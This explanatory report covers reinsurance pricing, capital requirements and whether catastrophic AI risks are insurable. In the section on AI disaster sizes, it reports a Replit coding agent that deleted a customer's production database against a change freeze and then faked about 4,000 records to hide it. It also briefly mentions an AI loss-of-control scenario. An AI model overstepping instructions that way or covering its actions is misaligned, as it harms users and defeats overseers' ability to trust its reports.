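# Whether catastrophic AI risks can be insured

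## What does a reinsurer do, and what makes a risk insurable?

Reinsurance is insurance for insurance companies. An insurer that covers thousands of houses, ships or lives can pay a reinsurer to take on part of the claims. The reinsurer can afford this because it also holds risks of other kinds, in other parts of the world, that seldom cause losses in the same year. Reinsurers have helped pay for hurricanes, earthquakes and the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Insurers, AI companies and researchers now want to know whether reinsurance could also cover disasters from advanced AI, such as a fault in one widely used model that stops work at thousands of businesses, or an epidemic that someone starts with an AI system's help. The answer depends largely on how reinsurers set prices and how much money they must hold to back each promise.

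### The path of a risk

For example, a hotel owner on the Florida coast pays a premium to an insurer, which promises to pay for storm damage. The insurer has made the same promise to several thousand other owners along that coast. It can absorb the cost of damage to one building, but a hurricane could damage many at once, so it buys cover from several reinsurers. The insurer is then called the cedent, because it cedes part of its risk to the reinsurers, along with part of its premium.

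The reinsurers hold the Florida storm risk alongside the risk of Japanese earthquakes and European floods. A reinsurer that still has more Florida risk than it wants can pay other reinsurers to take some of it, which is called retrocession. It can also sell the risk to investors, for instance through a catastrophe bond, whose buyers lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster happens. Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, describes this chain in its guide *The benefit of global diversification* (2016).

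Insurers' dependence on reinsurers is clearest in a bad year. In 2005, Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma all hit the United States. According to Swiss Re, about 12% of the country's direct insurers received reinsurance payments that year at least as large as their shareholders' equity. Many of them could hardly have survived without the money.

An insurer that buys reinsurance still owes the hotel owner even if a reinsurer fails, so insurers usually spread their cover over several reinsurers and cap what any one of them may owe.

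### Layers, and what a premium pays for

In the simplest reinsurance contract, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premium, such as 20%, and pays the same share of the claims. For disasters, insurers more often buy a layer, which covers losses between a floor and a ceiling. Suppose the Florida insurer buys cover of $200 million in excess of $100 million for any one hurricane. The $100 million floor is called the attachment point, and the $200 million of cover is the limit. A hurricane that costs the insurer $80 million falls below the layer, so the insurer pays all of it. At $250 million, the insurer pays the first $100 million and the reinsurers pay the other $150 million. At $400 million, the reinsurers pay their full $200 million and the insurer pays the other $200 million itself, unless it has bought a further layer on top.

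The premium for a layer has three main parts, and often a broker's fee on top. The first part is the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss times its probability. If a layer has a claims history, reinsurers can estimate the expected loss from it. Eves (2023), in *IAA Risk Book Reinsurance*, a chapter for the International Actuarial Association, works through a small case with fifteen losses over ten years and a layer of 1,000 in excess of 1,000. The layer pays 500 on a loss of 1,500, nothing on a loss of 900, and the full 1,000 on a loss of 3,500. Over the ten years it would have paid 6,900, while policyholders paid the insurer 111,000 in premiums, so the reinsurer starts from a "burning cost" of 6.22% of those premiums. In practice, the reinsurer would first restate the old losses at today's prices and adjust for any other trend.

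The second part of the price is expenses. The third is the risk load, which pays for the capital the reinsurer puts at risk. For rare disasters, the risk load is most of the price.

The Florida layer shows why. We can simplify by assuming that a hurricane big enough to use up the whole layer comes once a century on average, and that smaller ones cause no loss to it. The expected loss is then 1% of $200 million, or $2 million a year. But a reinsurer that held only this contract would need nearly $200 million on hand every year in case the hurricane came. If its investors want 5% a year more than a safe investment would earn, and expenses are $0.4 million, the premium is about $11.8 million. About $9.4 million of that is risk load, almost five times the expected loss. The 5% is invented, but a risk load larger than the expected loss is realistic. Eves notes that the risk margin may be a multiple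 of the expected loss for events with a return period of 100 years.

A risk load also has to cover the insurer's uncertainty about its own estimates. Biener and Eling (2012), in *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*, divide the load, which they call a safety loading, into one part for process risk, the ordinary variation of claims around their average, and another for parameter risk, the chance that the insurer has the average wrong. A reinsurer with a century of storm records worries mostly about process risk, but with a new technology, parameter risk can easily be the larger of the two.

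### Capital for a very bad year

Insurers hold two kinds of money to pay claims. Reserves cover the claims they expect. Risk capital is extra money for years that turn out much worse than expected.

Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, requires them to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss. Actuaries express this as a 99.5% value at risk over one year, which is the smallest amount that the insurer's total loss for the year has at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding. The standard applies to each year separately, so a company that exactly meets it every year has about a 22% chance of at least one annual loss above that amount in fifty years.

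Reinsurance largely serves to reduce how much of this capital an insurer needs. In an example from Eves, an insurer without reinsurance expects to earn 24,996 a year from underwriting but would lose 50,235 at the one-in-200 point. With reinsurance, it expects to earn only 16,270, but its loss at that point falls to 15,000. Its expected profit falls by about a third and the capital it needs falls by about 70%, so its return on that capital more than doubles. Eves calls the example "ideal" because it ignores errors in the model and the question of whether value at risk is a sound measure.

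Value at risk marks a point on the loss curve but doesn't measure the losses beyond it, which matters for catastrophes. For example, an insurer might have a single contract that pays out $1 billion if a certain disaster happens, with a probability of one in 250 each year. Its 99.5% value at risk is zero, because in 99.6% of years nothing happens. Taken literally, the standard would let the insurer hold no capital against that contract. Many of the AI disasters that worry people would also fall beyond the 99.5% point, if they are insurable at all.

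### Why pooling works, and when it stops working

To see the arithmetic behind insurance, suppose each policy has a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 claim, so its expected annual loss is $1,000. Suppose also that losses are independent, meaning a claim on one policy doesn't change the probability of a claim on any other. The table shows how much capital an insurer needs, above the expected loss, to meet the 99.5% standard.

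| Policies in the pool | Expected claims per year | Claims at the one-in-200 point | Capital needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | $99,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | $3,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 127 | about $270 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 10,257 | about $26 |

The expected loss per policy is $1,000 in every row, but the uncertainty around it shrinks as the pool grows. The typical swing in total claims grows with the square root of the number of policies, while premium income grows in proportion to the number of policies, so the insurer needs less capital for each one. This is the law of large numbers, and it is why a homeowner can buy $100,000 of cover for not much more than $1,000, even though nobody could sensibly sell that policy on its own.

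The opposite extreme from independent losses is a single event, with a 1% chance per year, that produces a claim on every policy at once. The expected loss is still $1,000 per policy, but the pool of 10,000 could now owe $1 billion. It needs $99,000 of capital for each policy, exactly as much as a pool of one, so selling more policies doesn't help. Most real risks fall somewhere between these two cases, and insurers often have trouble because they don't know where a particular risk falls.

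The table also makes a second assumption, that the insurer knows the loss probability is 1%. Insurers usually estimate this from past claims. A risk is stationary if its loss probabilities stay the same over time, so that past losses are a guide to future ones, though the losses themselves can still vary from year to year. Suppose the true probability has risen from 1% to 2% since the insurer collected its data. The pool of 10,000 has money for about 127 claims but should now expect 200, so it will run short in practically every year. A larger pool doesn't help here either, because pooling averages out chance variation but not an error that affects every policy in the same direction. The pool of a million has money for about 10,257 claims and will get about 20,000.

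Insurers can tolerate some change in the pattern of losses over time, because they adjust past losses for inflation and can reprice most policies every year. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that loss distributions must be stable or change gradually. They doubt that frontier AI meets this requirement.

### Berliner's criteria

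Independence and predictability are two conditions among several. In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner listed nine criteria that researchers and insurers still use to judge whether a risk is insurable.

| Group | Criterion | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of loss | Losses are accidental and independent, and insurers can estimate their probability |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | No single event can ruin the insurer |
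| Actuarial | Average loss | The typical loss per event is moderate |
| Actuarial | Loss exposure | Losses are frequent enough, or policies numerous enough, for averages to mean something |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Buyers do not know far more about the risk than the insurer does, and do not turn careless once they have cover |
| Market | Premium | The price covers the insurer's costs, including capital, and buyers can afford it |
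| Market | Cover limits | The policy pays enough to be worth having |
| Societal | Public policy | The cover does not reward crime or otherwise offend a society's values |
| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law permits it |

The fourth row has an "or" because researchers disagree. Berliner wanted frequent losses. Biener and Eling argue that the requirement is a large pool of policies, not frequent losses, and that very frequent losses are hard to insure because the cost of handling all the small claims can push the premium above what the cover is worth. The fifth row combines the problems of adverse selection, which is the tendency of people who know they are bad risks to buy the most insurance, and moral hazard, which is the tendency to take more risk once someone else will pay.

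Insurers can reach different answers when they apply these criteria to the same risk. The Geneva Association's *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (2020), from an insurance industry research body, states that a risk is uninsurable for an insurer if it fails even one criterion, but also that insurability is not an exact science and no objective attribute settles the matter. Both statements can be true because many of the criteria use imprecise terms. Whether a maximum loss is "manageable" or an average loss is "moderate" depends on the insurer's balance sheet and how much risk its owners will accept. Berliner wrote in 1985 that the limits of insurability could only be analysed, never defined, and he meant the criteria as a checklist for each insurer to go through.

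Cyber insurance shows that a market can form even when a risk meets the criteria for insurability poorly. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) examines 994 cyber losses and applies Berliner's criteria. It finds highly interrelated losses, too little data and severe information asymmetries. By then, insurers in the United States were collecting about $1.3 billion a year in cyber premiums, but these problems limited the amount of cover, and only about 6% of American companies and 10% of European corporations had bought any. So "uninsurable" can mean that no policy exists at any price, but more often it means that the limit is too low or the premium too high for most buyers.

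A single event can cause both insurable and uninsurable losses. The Geneva Association judged deaths from a pandemic insurable but business closures mostly uninsurable, because lockdowns hit nearly every business at the same time and insurance works by spreading the losses of a few over the many who escaped. An AI disaster could similarly cause some losses that insurers can cover and others far beyond what they can cover.

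The criteria that cause problems vary by market. Biener and Eling found that 41% of 131 studies of microinsurance, the small policies that poor households buy, raised information asymmetry, while only 5% raised the maximum possible loss. The maximum possible loss is a greater concern for generative AI. The Geneva Association (2025) graded generative AI risk on each criterion, from minimal challenges to outright violation under traditional insurance models. The main problems were excessive maximum losses, large average losses and information asymmetries. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce Berliner's list to six criteria and list independence separately. They see only one truly new difficulty with AI, which is that a single failed model could produce losses for many insurers at once.

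### How large an AI disaster could be

Disasters vary enormously in size, and an argument about insurance that holds at one size can be wrong at another. Trout and colleagues give rough boundaries between sizes. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a large market for AI insurance, but the boundaries broadly follow the insurance industry's own usage.

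Insurers start to call an event a catastrophe when losses reach hundreds of millions of dollars. AI could plausibly cause a loss of that size. Despite instructions to freeze all changes, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database and then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. If a faulty update caused a popular agent to do the same at 500 companies, and each lost $1 million, the total loss would be $500 million.

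Trout and colleagues judge that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed what they can pay. They compare such losses to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a defective update to a security program crashed computers around the world, at an estimated cost to the United States of tens of billions of dollars. The AI counterpart would be a long outage or a hidden defect at a company whose model thousands of other businesses have built into their daily work.

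The next class is societal-scale risks, which are possible disasters with direct losses of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. The usual example is bioterrorism, in which an AI system helps someone make and release a dangerous pathogen. For comparison, Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that direct, health-related losses from COVID-19 came to more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. The lower limit of this class is unclear, because Trout and colleagues also use a rule of thumb of $50 billion. The September 11 attacks would meet that lower threshold but not the higher one, since the loss of life and property came to about $56 billion in 2026 dollars. Including lost economic output, the total was around $150 billion.

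The most extreme AI risk is human extinction, which some experts warn could result from a loss of control. In that scenario, advanced AI systems pursue goals that conflict with those of the people who run them, and nobody can regain control. Insurance could not cover extinction because no insurers or policyholders would survive.

People who write about AI policy often reserve "catastrophic" for the upper end of this range, roughly societal-scale losses and above, but to a reinsurer a $300 million loss can be a catastrophe. An underwriter who says that catastrophic AI risk is insurable and a safety researcher who says that it isn't may therefore be talking about losses that differ in size by a factor of a thousand.

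## How does a reinsurer price a risk that offsets what it already holds?

The $11.8 million premium for the Florida layer was calculated for a reinsurer with no other contracts. In practice, reinsurers hold many, and the capital that a new one requires depends on how its losses correlate with those of the rest. If a contract tends to lose money in years when the others do well, it adds little to the total loss in a very bad year and may even reduce it. A reinsurer can then charge much less than $11.8 million and still satisfy its investors.

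The actuary Rodney Kreps turned this idea into a formula in *Reinsurer Risk Loads from Marginal Surplus Requirements* (1990). The paper defines the risk load as the cost of the extra capital a company needs to keep its chance of ruin the same after it takes on a contract.

### Kreps's formula

A reinsurer's book is the set of contracts it already holds. Let S be the standard deviation of the book's yearly losses, which measures how far they typically stray from their average. In a very bad year, losses exceed the average by z times S, where the reinsurer chooses z according to how small a chance of ruin it will accept. If losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and z is 3.1, losses exceed that level in about one year in a thousand.

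The company can pay for part of that bad year out of R, the profit it expects in an average year. The rest must come from its risk capital, which Kreps calls surplus and writes as V:

V = zS − R

Now suppose the company adds a contract with a risk load of r. Its expected profit rises to R + r, and the standard deviation of its losses changes from S to S′. The extra surplus it needs is

V′ − V = z(S′ − S) − r

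The load has a minus sign because it is also money available for claims. If management requires a yield of y on the extra surplus, the load must equal y times that surplus:

r = y[z(S′ − S) − r]

Collecting the two r terms gives Kreps's result:

r = [yz/(1 + y)](S′ − S)

The first bracket is the same for every contract the company considers. The second depends on the contract's own standard deviation, σ, and on its correlation with the book, ρ. A correlation of 1 means that the contract's losses rise and fall exactly in step with the book's, 0 means that neither tends to rise with the other, and −1 means that they move in exactly opposite directions. The new standard deviation is

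S′ = √(S² + σ² + 2ρSσ)

The example uses a z of 3.1, a required yield of 12%, a book with a standard deviation of $100 million and a contract with a standard deviation of $10 million. The first bracket is then 0.332. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Correlation with the book | New standard deviation | Change | Risk load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.00 | +10.00 | 3.32 |
| 0.5 | 105.36 | +5.36 | 1.78 |
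| 0 | 100.50 | +0.50 | 0.17 |
| −0.5 | 95.39 | −4.61 | −1.53 |

If a new contract's correlation with the reinsurer's existing book is 1, the load is as high as it would be for a company with no other contracts. At a correlation of zero, the load is 95% lower, so a contract that is unrelated to the book can be cheap even if it doesn't offset it.

The load turns negative when the contract makes the whole book less volatile, that is, when the correlation ρ is below −σ/2S. The threshold here is −0.05, but it would be −0.25 for a contract five times as volatile, so a weaker negative correlation is enough when the contract is less volatile.

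A negative load means the reinsurer would accept a premium below the expected loss, leaving expenses aside. Suppose the contract in the bottom row has an expected loss of $5 million. The formula gives a premium of $3.47 million, so the reinsurer expects to lose $1.53 million a year on the contract. But the contract also reduces the surplus it needs by $12.75 million, which at 12% a year saves it $1.53 million. The reinsurer is in effect buying protection from its own customer, because an insurer makes the same trade when it buys reinsurance.

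Few contracts offset the risks a reinsurer already holds. In the property catastrophe model used in *An Application of Game Theory* (Mango 1998), the covariance between a new account and the existing book is always positive if any event can damage both, because no storm causes a loss on one policy and a gain on another. Two contracts offset each other only if the event that raises claims on one lowers them on the other. The standard example is life insurance and pensions, because early deaths cost life insurers money and save pension providers money.

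### Where the formula breaks down

Kreps uses the same z before and after the company adds the contract. That is reasonable for a small contract, which barely changes the shape of the book's loss distribution, but a very large contract can change the shape completely, and the standard deviation hardly reflects that change.

Suppose the same reinsurer, with normally distributed losses on its existing book, sells a contract that has a one in 500 chance each year of paying out $1 billion, independent of everything else in the book. The contract's standard deviation is about $45 million, and adding it raises the book's standard deviation from $100 million to about $109.5 million. Under the formula, the company needs about $30 million more to withstand a bad year, and the load is $3.2 million. But before the sale it had only $310 million to cover losses above the average, so a $1 billion claim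 would almost certainly ruin it. The sale raises its chance of ruin from about one in 1,000 to about one in 340. Reversing that increase would take about $690 million more, with a load of about $74 million, 23 times what the formula gives. A $10 billion layer against a single AI catastrophe would put most reinsurers in this position.

The formula also assumes the reinsurer knows the correlation. Small errors in it matter most for the contracts that seem to diversify the portfolio best. If the correlation in the example is really 0.1 but the reinsurer assumed zero, it should have charged a load of $0.49 million, three times what it did. A single correlation also summarizes good and bad years together. Two risks can look unrelated for decades and still produce their worst losses in the same year, when the reinsurer most needs its capital.

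### Why reinsurers care about their own portfolios

Kreps takes the required yield as given. Standard finance theory suggests that the required yield for catastrophe risk should be close to the return on a safe investment. Shareholders own pieces of many companies, so a hurricane that hurts one reinsurer has little effect on them, and they should demand extra return only for risks that move with the whole stock market. *The Marginal Cost of Risk in a Multi-Period Risk Model* (Bauer and Zanjani, 2013) notes that natural catastrophes have little to do with the stock market, yet catastrophe reinsurers set targets for their return on equity well above the risk-free rate. If the theory fully explained required yields, a reinsurer would have no reason to give a discount for diversification, because its shareholders could diversify for themselves.

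*Risk Management, Capital Budgeting and Capital Structure Policy for Insurers and Reinsurers* (Froot, 2003) attributes the gap to costs that the standard theory leaves out. Holding capital is expensive because the company pays tax on what the capital earns, a tax investors would avoid by keeping the money in a mutual fund. Shareholders also have trouble checking whether managers are using a large cash reserve well. So a reinsurer can't simply hold enough capital to ignore risk.

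Holding too little capital is also expensive. After a large loss, a reinsurer has to raise money on poor terms or pass up profitable business. It may also lose customers, who care more than shareholders about an insurer's failure because a policyholder usually relies on one insurer and needs the money just after a loss, while a shareholder can spread investments over many companies. Froot cites a survey in which people wanted a discount of 20% to 30% on a policy with a 1% chance of not paying. In *Capital and Value of Risk Transfer*, Froot, Venter and Major review evidence that real customers behave similarly. In one study, insurers with weak credit ratings lost around 20% of their business in the two years after a downgrade, while highly rated ones lost about 5%.

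From these costs, Froot derives the return that an insurer should require on a new contract. It is the sum of three parts:

- the contract's covariance with the stock market, multiplied by the usual market price of risk
- the covariance of its insurance losses with the company's own funds, multiplied by a price that reflects how strongly customers react to the company's riskiness and how costly outside money is
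- its covariance with the insurance risks already in the book, multiplied by a price for the lopsidedness of those risks, which bring many small gains and an occasional huge loss

The middle part plays the same role as Kreps's S′ − S, and it gives a reason for charging for risks that shareholders could diversify away. Froot's model also has a weakness with large contracts, because Froot gets an exact solution by assuming that the new contract's losses are symmetric around their average. Losses on a catastrophe layer are far from symmetric, and Froot acknowledges that the assumption leads to pricing errors.

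The last two prices in the list fall toward zero when a company has plenty of capital, so an offsetting contract is worth most to a reinsurer that is short of capital. The same holds in Kreps's formula if scarce capital means a higher required yield. At a 12% yield, the load on the example contract is $4.85 million lower at a correlation of −0.5 than at 1. At a 24% yield, the difference is $8.76 million.

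Reinsurance prices seem to depend on how much capital is available. In *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, Froot and O'Connell (1999) used 25 years of contract records from the broker Guy Carpenter to test whether prices rise after a disaster because reinsurers decide disasters are more likely than they had thought, or because they have less capital left to back new cover. The shortage of capital explained most of the pattern. Their later paper, *On The Pricing of Intermediated Risks* (2008), analyzed contracts from 1970 to 1994 and found that prices were generally above fair value, especially after large events. Reinsurers' market power could not fully explain this, and their high cost of capital appeared to be important.

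### Dividing capital that every contract shares

Kreps's formula prices each contract as if it were the last to join the book. This causes a problem at renewal, when a reinsurer reprices all its contracts and treats each one as the last. Gogol, in a reply published under the same title as Kreps's paper, imagines a reinsurer with 1,000 independent contracts of equal volatility. Adding one more contract raises the standard deviation of total losses by about one part in 2,000. If the reinsurer prices all 1,000 on that basis, it charges for only half of its surplus, and its investors earn about half the yield they were promised.

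Mango shows the same problem with two property accounts, X and Y, and adds a comparison with variance, the square of the standard deviation. The table gives the risk load on each account in dollars, rounded. The last row applies Mango's proposed solution to his figures.

| Method | X | Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X joins first, then Y | 1,462 | 117 | 1,579 |
| Each priced as the last to join, by standard deviation | 1,376 | 117 | 1,494 |
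| Each priced as the last to join, by variance | 1,553 | 226 | 1,779 |
| Shared covariance split evenly | 1,453 | 126 | 1,579 |

The company needs $1,579 in total. It collects too little if it prices renewals by standard deviation, because each account gets the whole benefit of diversifying the other, and too much if it prices them by variance, because it charges each account for all of their shared covariance. It could fix an order of entry, as in the top row, but then the load on X would be $1,462 if it joined first and $1,376 if it joined second. Mango uses a solution from cooperative game theory, the study of how partners should divide a joint cost or gain, and splits the shared covariance evenly.

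The most common solution today is the Euler method. Each contract's charge is based on the rate at which the total capital requirement would change if the company held slightly more of that contract. According to *A tale of two allocations* (2026), the charges add up exactly to the total if increasing every contract by the same proportion also increases the capital requirement by that proportion. If the company measures risk by the standard deviation, each contract's share is its own standard deviation times its correlation with the whole book, including that contract.

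In the worked example, the Euler method gives a load of $0.33 million on the contract with zero correlation. This is twice Kreps's figure and restores the half that Gogol found missing. At a correlation of −0.5, the load is −$1.39 million instead of −$1.53 million, so an offsetting contract still earns a credit, but a slightly smaller one.

A negative charge can be the right price for a reinsurer, since a contract that reduces the capital the company needs should get credit for that. Some risk managers are uneasy about such credits. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025) compares several methods on five portfolios and finds that the Euler method is more likely to produce negative charges than one based on the Shapley value, which averages a member's marginal cost over every order in which the members could join. It treats this as a potential problem.

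Bauer and Zanjani review the whole dispute. They point out that a company doesn't set capital aside for each contract, because all of it is available to pay any claim. "Allocating" capital means deciding which contracts must earn the money that pays for it. They show that several sets of axioms, some game theory and some models of profit maximization all lead to the Euler method, but they give reasons not to rely on it too much.

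An older objection, from the economists Robert Merton and André Perold, is that allocated capital is a poor guide to deciding whether to enter or leave a whole line of business. In Mango's example, the even split charges account X $1,453, but dropping X would save the company only $1,376. The charges can also be unstable. Bauer and Zanjani tested different methods on simulated data from a catastrophe reinsurer and found that the methods regulators favour, which are based on the most extreme losses, gave rather unstable results.

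Their main objection is that allocation is based only on the capital a company has today. In a model that covers several years, the company can also raise money after a loss, and a large loss damages its future business. Except in special cases, prices based on current capital then fail to cover the true cost of risk. The method works again if "capital" includes money the company could still raise, the cost of a contract includes the harm that losses would do to future profits, and the measure of risk fits the business, though few of those quantities appear in a company's accounts.

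Myers and Read (2001), in *Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies*, warn that a company that gets these choices wrong in a competitive market may write unprofitable business and lose profitable business to rivals. For one small contract, Kreps's marginal cost is a sensible minimum price. A reinsurer considering a whole new line should instead compare the capital it would need with and without that line.

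### Who keeps the saving

Kreps's formula gives the lowest price a reinsurer can accept, but the buyer may be willing to pay much more. In *Discussion of paper published in Vol. 7, no. 1*, Mango, Major and colleagues (2013) give the example of an insurer with $500 million of catastrophe exposure and an expected loss of $15 million. If it kept the risk, the insurer would need about $91 million in premiums to cover its losses and the cost of its capital. Reinsurers offer to take the whole exposure for $50 million. Their capital costs less, partly because they pay lower taxes and partly because the insurer's losses make up only a small part of what they hold. The price implies a correlation of 0.60 between the insurer's losses and those of the whole catastrophe reinsurance market. The correlation between each layer of the insurer's losses and its total losses is higher, from 0.67 to 0.94.

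Competition determines how the two sides divide a gain like this. *Subgame Perfect Nash Equilibria in Large Reinsurance Markets* (Andraos, Ghossoub and Zhu, 2025) models a market with three insurers. A single reinsurer takes the entire gain of 2.93 units and leaves the insurers no better off than without reinsurance. When a second reinsurer enters, the insurers get 2.66 units between them, the first reinsurer keeps 0.27, and the second gets almost nothing. Each reinsurer profits only from the risks it can carry more cheaply than any other party. The reinsurers in this example are indifferent to risk, so their advantages come from lower expenses and different beliefs about losses. But a reinsurer whose advantage is a better-diversified book could be undercut in the same way.

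The loads in the worked example show how competition could affect who gets the saving from reinsurance. Suppose keeping the risk would cost the buyer $3.32 million above the expected loss. One reinsurer holds an unrelated book and could accept a load of $0.17 million, while its only rival holds a book with a correlation of 0.5 with the risk and needs $1.78 million. The first reinsurer can win the contract with a load just under $1.78 million. It keeps about $1.61 million of the saving and the buyer gets about $1.54 million. If another reinsurer with an unrelated book then enters, the two bid the load down toward $0.17 million and nearly all the saving goes to the buyer.

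Competition can lower premiums only so far, because reinsurers must still cover the cost of their capital. *A Two-layer Stochastic Game Approach to Reinsurance Contracting and Competition* (2024) models two reinsurers and finds that full competition pushes premiums down to the expected loss, which is best for the buyer. But the reinsurers in the model are risk-averse, and they would leave the business if they expected no profit.

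A market-wide discount depends on what most reinsurers hold, and one company's unusual book has little effect on it. Meyers (1996), in *The Competitive Market Equilibrium Risk Load Formula for Catastrophe Ratemaking*, derives a risk load that depends on a contract's covariance with the average book of all the insurers competing for it. In his example of an imaginary coastal state, two territories have the same expected loss per house, but the densely populated one has a higher risk load because insurers already have more to lose there in a hurricane. A reinsurer with little business in that territory can charge the going rate and keep the difference between it and the lower rate its own book would require.

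### What market prices show

Kreps reported that market prices seemed consistent with his approach in an empirical comparison. This is weak evidence of a discount for diversification, because his formula amounts to a multiple of each contract's standard deviation, and a high multiple could come from a high required yield as easily as from a high correlation.

Catastrophe bonds allow a better test, because investors can compare bonds on different disasters. Lane and Mahul (2008), in *Catastrophe Risk Pricing*, studied about 250 of them and found that the price of the risk averaged 2.69 times the expected loss over the long term. The multiple was much higher for wind damage in the United States, a peak peril that already makes up a large share of what investors hold, and lower for wind damage in Japan. Kreps's formula predicts this pattern for risks with a low correlation, and Japanese storms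 are at best unrelated to American ones.

The evidence from the more recent *Unveiling Nonlinear Dynamics in Catastrophe Bond Pricing* (2024) is less clear. About 59% of the bonds in its sample covered the United States alone. Bonds on rarely covered territories generally paid investors the least, probably because they were rare and diversified a portfolio well. Japanese bonds paid the most on average, but they also had the highest expected losses. Their high average payment therefore doesn't show that investors charged more for each dollar of expected loss, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Lane and Mahul. Lane and Mahul's comparison is more informative here because it separates the effect of expected loss on the price from the effect of the type of disaster.

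If investors accept a lower premium for a new risk because they hold little of it, that discount should shrink as the market for the risk grows. Investors who held as much Japanese wind risk as American wind risk would have no reason to accept less for the Japanese risk.

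## How much capital is saved by holding longevity and mortality risk together?

Under the European Union's rules, a company that would need 100 units of capital for life insurance alone and 100 for pensions alone needs about 122 for both. This figure is based on a correlation of −0.25 between the two risks, which supervisors chose by expert judgment because they had no suitable data. Models fitted to British death rates give correlations from about −0.2 to about −0.75, so the true saving could be slightly smaller or much larger than the rules allow.

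### Why lower death rates help one side and hurt the other

An annuity pays its holder a regular income for life. Companies that sell annuities and employers that promise pensions carry longevity risk, the risk that people live longer than expected and collect more payments. Life insurers carry mortality risk, the risk that people die sooner than expected. Actuaries call offsetting promises like these a natural hedge.

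The size of each effect depends on how death rates change with age. Among adults they rise by roughly 10% with each year of age, so if they fell by 20% at every age, each person would face the death rate of someone about two years younger. If the death rate at 65 is 1.2% a year, a 65-year-old can expect to live about 18.7 more years, or about 20.5 after the 20% fall. Ignoring interest, the pension then costs about 9% more.

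How much a life insurer gains when death rates fall depends on the policy. Term insurance pays only if the customer dies within a set period, such as the next ten years, so a 20% fall in death rates removes about 20% of the claims. But the gain stops when the policy ends, while a pension may run for another thirty or forty years. Whole-life insurance pays whenever the customer dies, so the same fall in death rates delays claims by about two years but doesn't remove them. At 3% interest, the delay saves the insurer around 6% of each claim.

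### How a longevity swap moves the risk

A life reinsurer can take on longevity risk without selling annuities by signing a longevity swap with a pension plan or an annuity company. Each year the plan pays the reinsurer a fixed amount, based on how many pensioners the two sides expected to be alive, plus a fee. The reinsurer pays the plan an amount based on how many actually are alive. In practice, whichever side owes more pays the other the difference.

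Suppose a plan has 10,000 pensioners aged 65 who each receive $10,000 a year, with the death rates above, and those rates turn out 20% lower than expected from the start. Leaving out the fee, the payments look like this:

| Year of the swap | Expected survivors | Actual survivors | Net payment to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,140 | 8,480 | $3.4 million |
| 20 | 4,650 | 5,420 | $7.7 million |
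| 30 | 1,010 | 1,600 | $5.9 million |

Over the life of the swap, the reinsurer pays about $175 million more than it receives. If death rates had been higher than expected, the plan would have paid the difference to the reinsurer. The plan keeps its investments, so the reinsurer takes on the longevity risk but not the risk that shares or bonds lose value.

Reinsurers were slow to take on longevity risk. *On the effectiveness of natural hedging for insurance companies and pension plans* (Li and Haberman, 2015) cites a 2005 assessment that reinsurance for this risk was practically non-existent because reinsurers had little appetite for it. Between 2009 and 2011, however, longevity swaps covered about £14 billion of pension liabilities in the United Kingdom. *Geographical Diversification and Longevity Risk Mitigation in Annuity Portfolios* (De Rosa, Luciano and Regis, 2021) refers to a high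 number of recent contracts and attributes this partly to the diversification that swaps offer.

Cox and Lin proposed a variant in 2007 that a life insurer and a pension plan can use without a reinsurer. The plan pays the insurer more when more of the insurer's customers die, and the insurer pays the plan more when more of the plan's pensioners survive, so each side receives money when its own costs are high. But each also depends on the other still being solvent decades later, which is one reason to deal with a large reinsurer instead.

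### The European formula

Under Solvency II, the capital an insurer must hold for each of these risks is the amount it would lose if death rates suddenly changed. The change is a permanent rise of 15% for mortality risk and a permanent fall of 20% for longevity risk, according to the *Mortality risk sub-module* and *Longevity risk sub-module* from EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor.

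The company then combines the two amounts with a square-root formula, given in EIOPA's *Correlation coefficients*. If M is the requirement for mortality risk and L is the requirement for longevity risk, and the company has no other life insurance risks, the formula is

Total = √(M² + L² + 2 × c × M × L)

where c is the correlation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014) sets c at −0.25. The United Kingdom kept the same figure after leaving the European Union, as the PRA Rulebook's *Solvency Capital Requirement Standard Formula* shows. The European Commission's regulation *amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) revises many other parts of the formula but leaves the 15%, the 20% and the −0.25 alone.

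With M and L both at 100, the total is the square root of 15,000, or about 122, so the second risk adds about 22 instead of 100. At the 5% a year that investors wanted in the Florida example, a company with only longevity risk must charge about 5 a year for its capital, while a life reinsurer that already holds 100 for mortality risk can charge about 1.1.

The table shows how strongly this depends on the correlation.

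| Correlation | Capital for both | Added by the second risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 0 | 141 | 41 |
| −0.2 | 126 | 26 |
| −0.25 | 122 | 22 |
| −0.75 | 71 | −29 |
| −1 | 0 | −100 |

At a correlation of −0.25, most of the saving comes from holding two separate risks rather than from the offset between them. Two unrelated risks would save 59 of the 200, and the negative correlation saves another 19. A life insurer could get the 59 by adding earthquake risk or any other risk unrelated to death rates.

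The saving also depends on the relative sizes of the two books. A company with a capital requirement of 100 for mortality risk can add longevity risk that would require 50 alone, and its total stays at 100. If it adds only 25, the total falls to 97. Beyond 50, each further addition of longevity risk raises the total by more than the last, and a reinsurer that takes on far more pensions than it has life insurance to match must hold nearly the full requirement for longevity. For example, requirements of 400 for longevity and 100 for mortality give a total of 387. The amount of longevity risk a life reinsurer can add with little extra capital is therefore limited by how much life insurance it holds.

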